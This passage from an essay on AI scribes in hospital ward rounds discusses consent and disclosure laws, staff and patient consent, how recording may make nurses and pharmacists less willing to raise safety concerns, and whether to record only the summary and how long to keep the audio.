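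Neither disclosure law mentions staff, relatives or the patient in the next bed. Both concern visits, appointments or treatment, so it is unclear whether they cover a team discussing a patient in the corridor. PYMNTS notes that HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, has no specific rule about telling patients that a scribe is in use. Texas requires plain-language notice when AI is used in treatment, according to Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026). That requirement might apply to software that suggests orders even where it doesn't apply to software that only writes notes.

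General recording laws can require much more. Florida's requires consent from everyone in a conversation before anyone records it. The law firm Phelps Dunbar advises providers not to start an AI scribe until the patient and any relatives or staff it will record have agreed. On a round with ten people, one refusal would keep the recorder off, and a cardiologist who joins at the fourth patient would have to agree before speaking.

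Consent from patients is difficult for other reasons. Some of the Irish doctors' patients had dementia or delirium and couldn't have consented. If some patients in a bay agree and others don't, the resident has to switch the recorder on and off between beds, and a microphone at one bed may still pick up what is said at the next.

LAMMICO, a malpractice insurer, advises practices to decide in advance what notice relatives, interpreters and trainees need, and what staff should do if a patient objects. The UCLA clinicians suggested an announcement at the start and a visible sign that the device is recording. The sign would most help people who arrive late and miss the announcement. A patient in the next bed may see the sign without knowing what it means, so staff would have to explain it or move the conversation away.

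A resident can hardly refuse in front of the attending physician who wants the scribe, so the hospital should ask staff for consent in private and let them decline without giving a reason. Enrolling a voice needs separate consent, because the hospital could use the stored sample to find that person in other recordings. If a doctor declines enrolment, the software can label the voice "unidentified" and prompt the team to confirm anything that depends on who was speaking.

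### How much of the discussion to record

A team could miss more safety problems if people spoke less. In simulated rounds that Bordley and colleagues ran, interns alone recognised 30.4% of the safety problems, pharmacists 19.6% and nurses 15.6%, while whole teams recognised 68.6%. The individual figures add up to nearly the team's total, so colleagues seem to have noticed mostly different problems. If recording led nurses and pharmacists to mention only half of the problems they noticed, the team might recognise only about half of all the problems. That loss would outweigh the benefit of eliminating a 9% rate of mostly harmless order errors.

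A team can avoid much of this exchange by asking for precise speech only at the end. People can still say "maybe" or "I'd restart it" during the discussion if the resident states the outcome afterwards. A clear ending helps the patient, the nurse and the student as much as it helps the software. Asking people to phrase every remark with the software in mind is much riskier, because junior colleagues often raise doubts through tentative remarks.

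The hospital could go further and record only the summary. The software would then never receive the cardiologist's rejected proposal as a live suggestion, and the recording would include far fewer people. But the note would lose any reasoning that wasn't repeated in the summary, and the software couldn't check the summary against the discussion. If the resident forgot the haemoglobin test and nobody noticed, the recording would not mention it. The software would also save little work, since the resident would in effect be dictating the orders. Recording only the summary still seems the safer way to start for a ward that mainly wants help with orders.

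A ward that wants full notes has to record the discussion, so the rules on keeping recordings matter a great deal. The hospital could delete the audio once a doctor has signed the day's orders, refuse to use transcripts to assess trainees, and refer to roles instead of names in the note. Deleting recordings could remove the only evidence of a missed order, but keeping everything may lead staff to settle their disagreements in the office before the round. The patient would then no longer hear the doubts about the plan, and the software would receive a confident decision without the objections that might have led it to ask a question.
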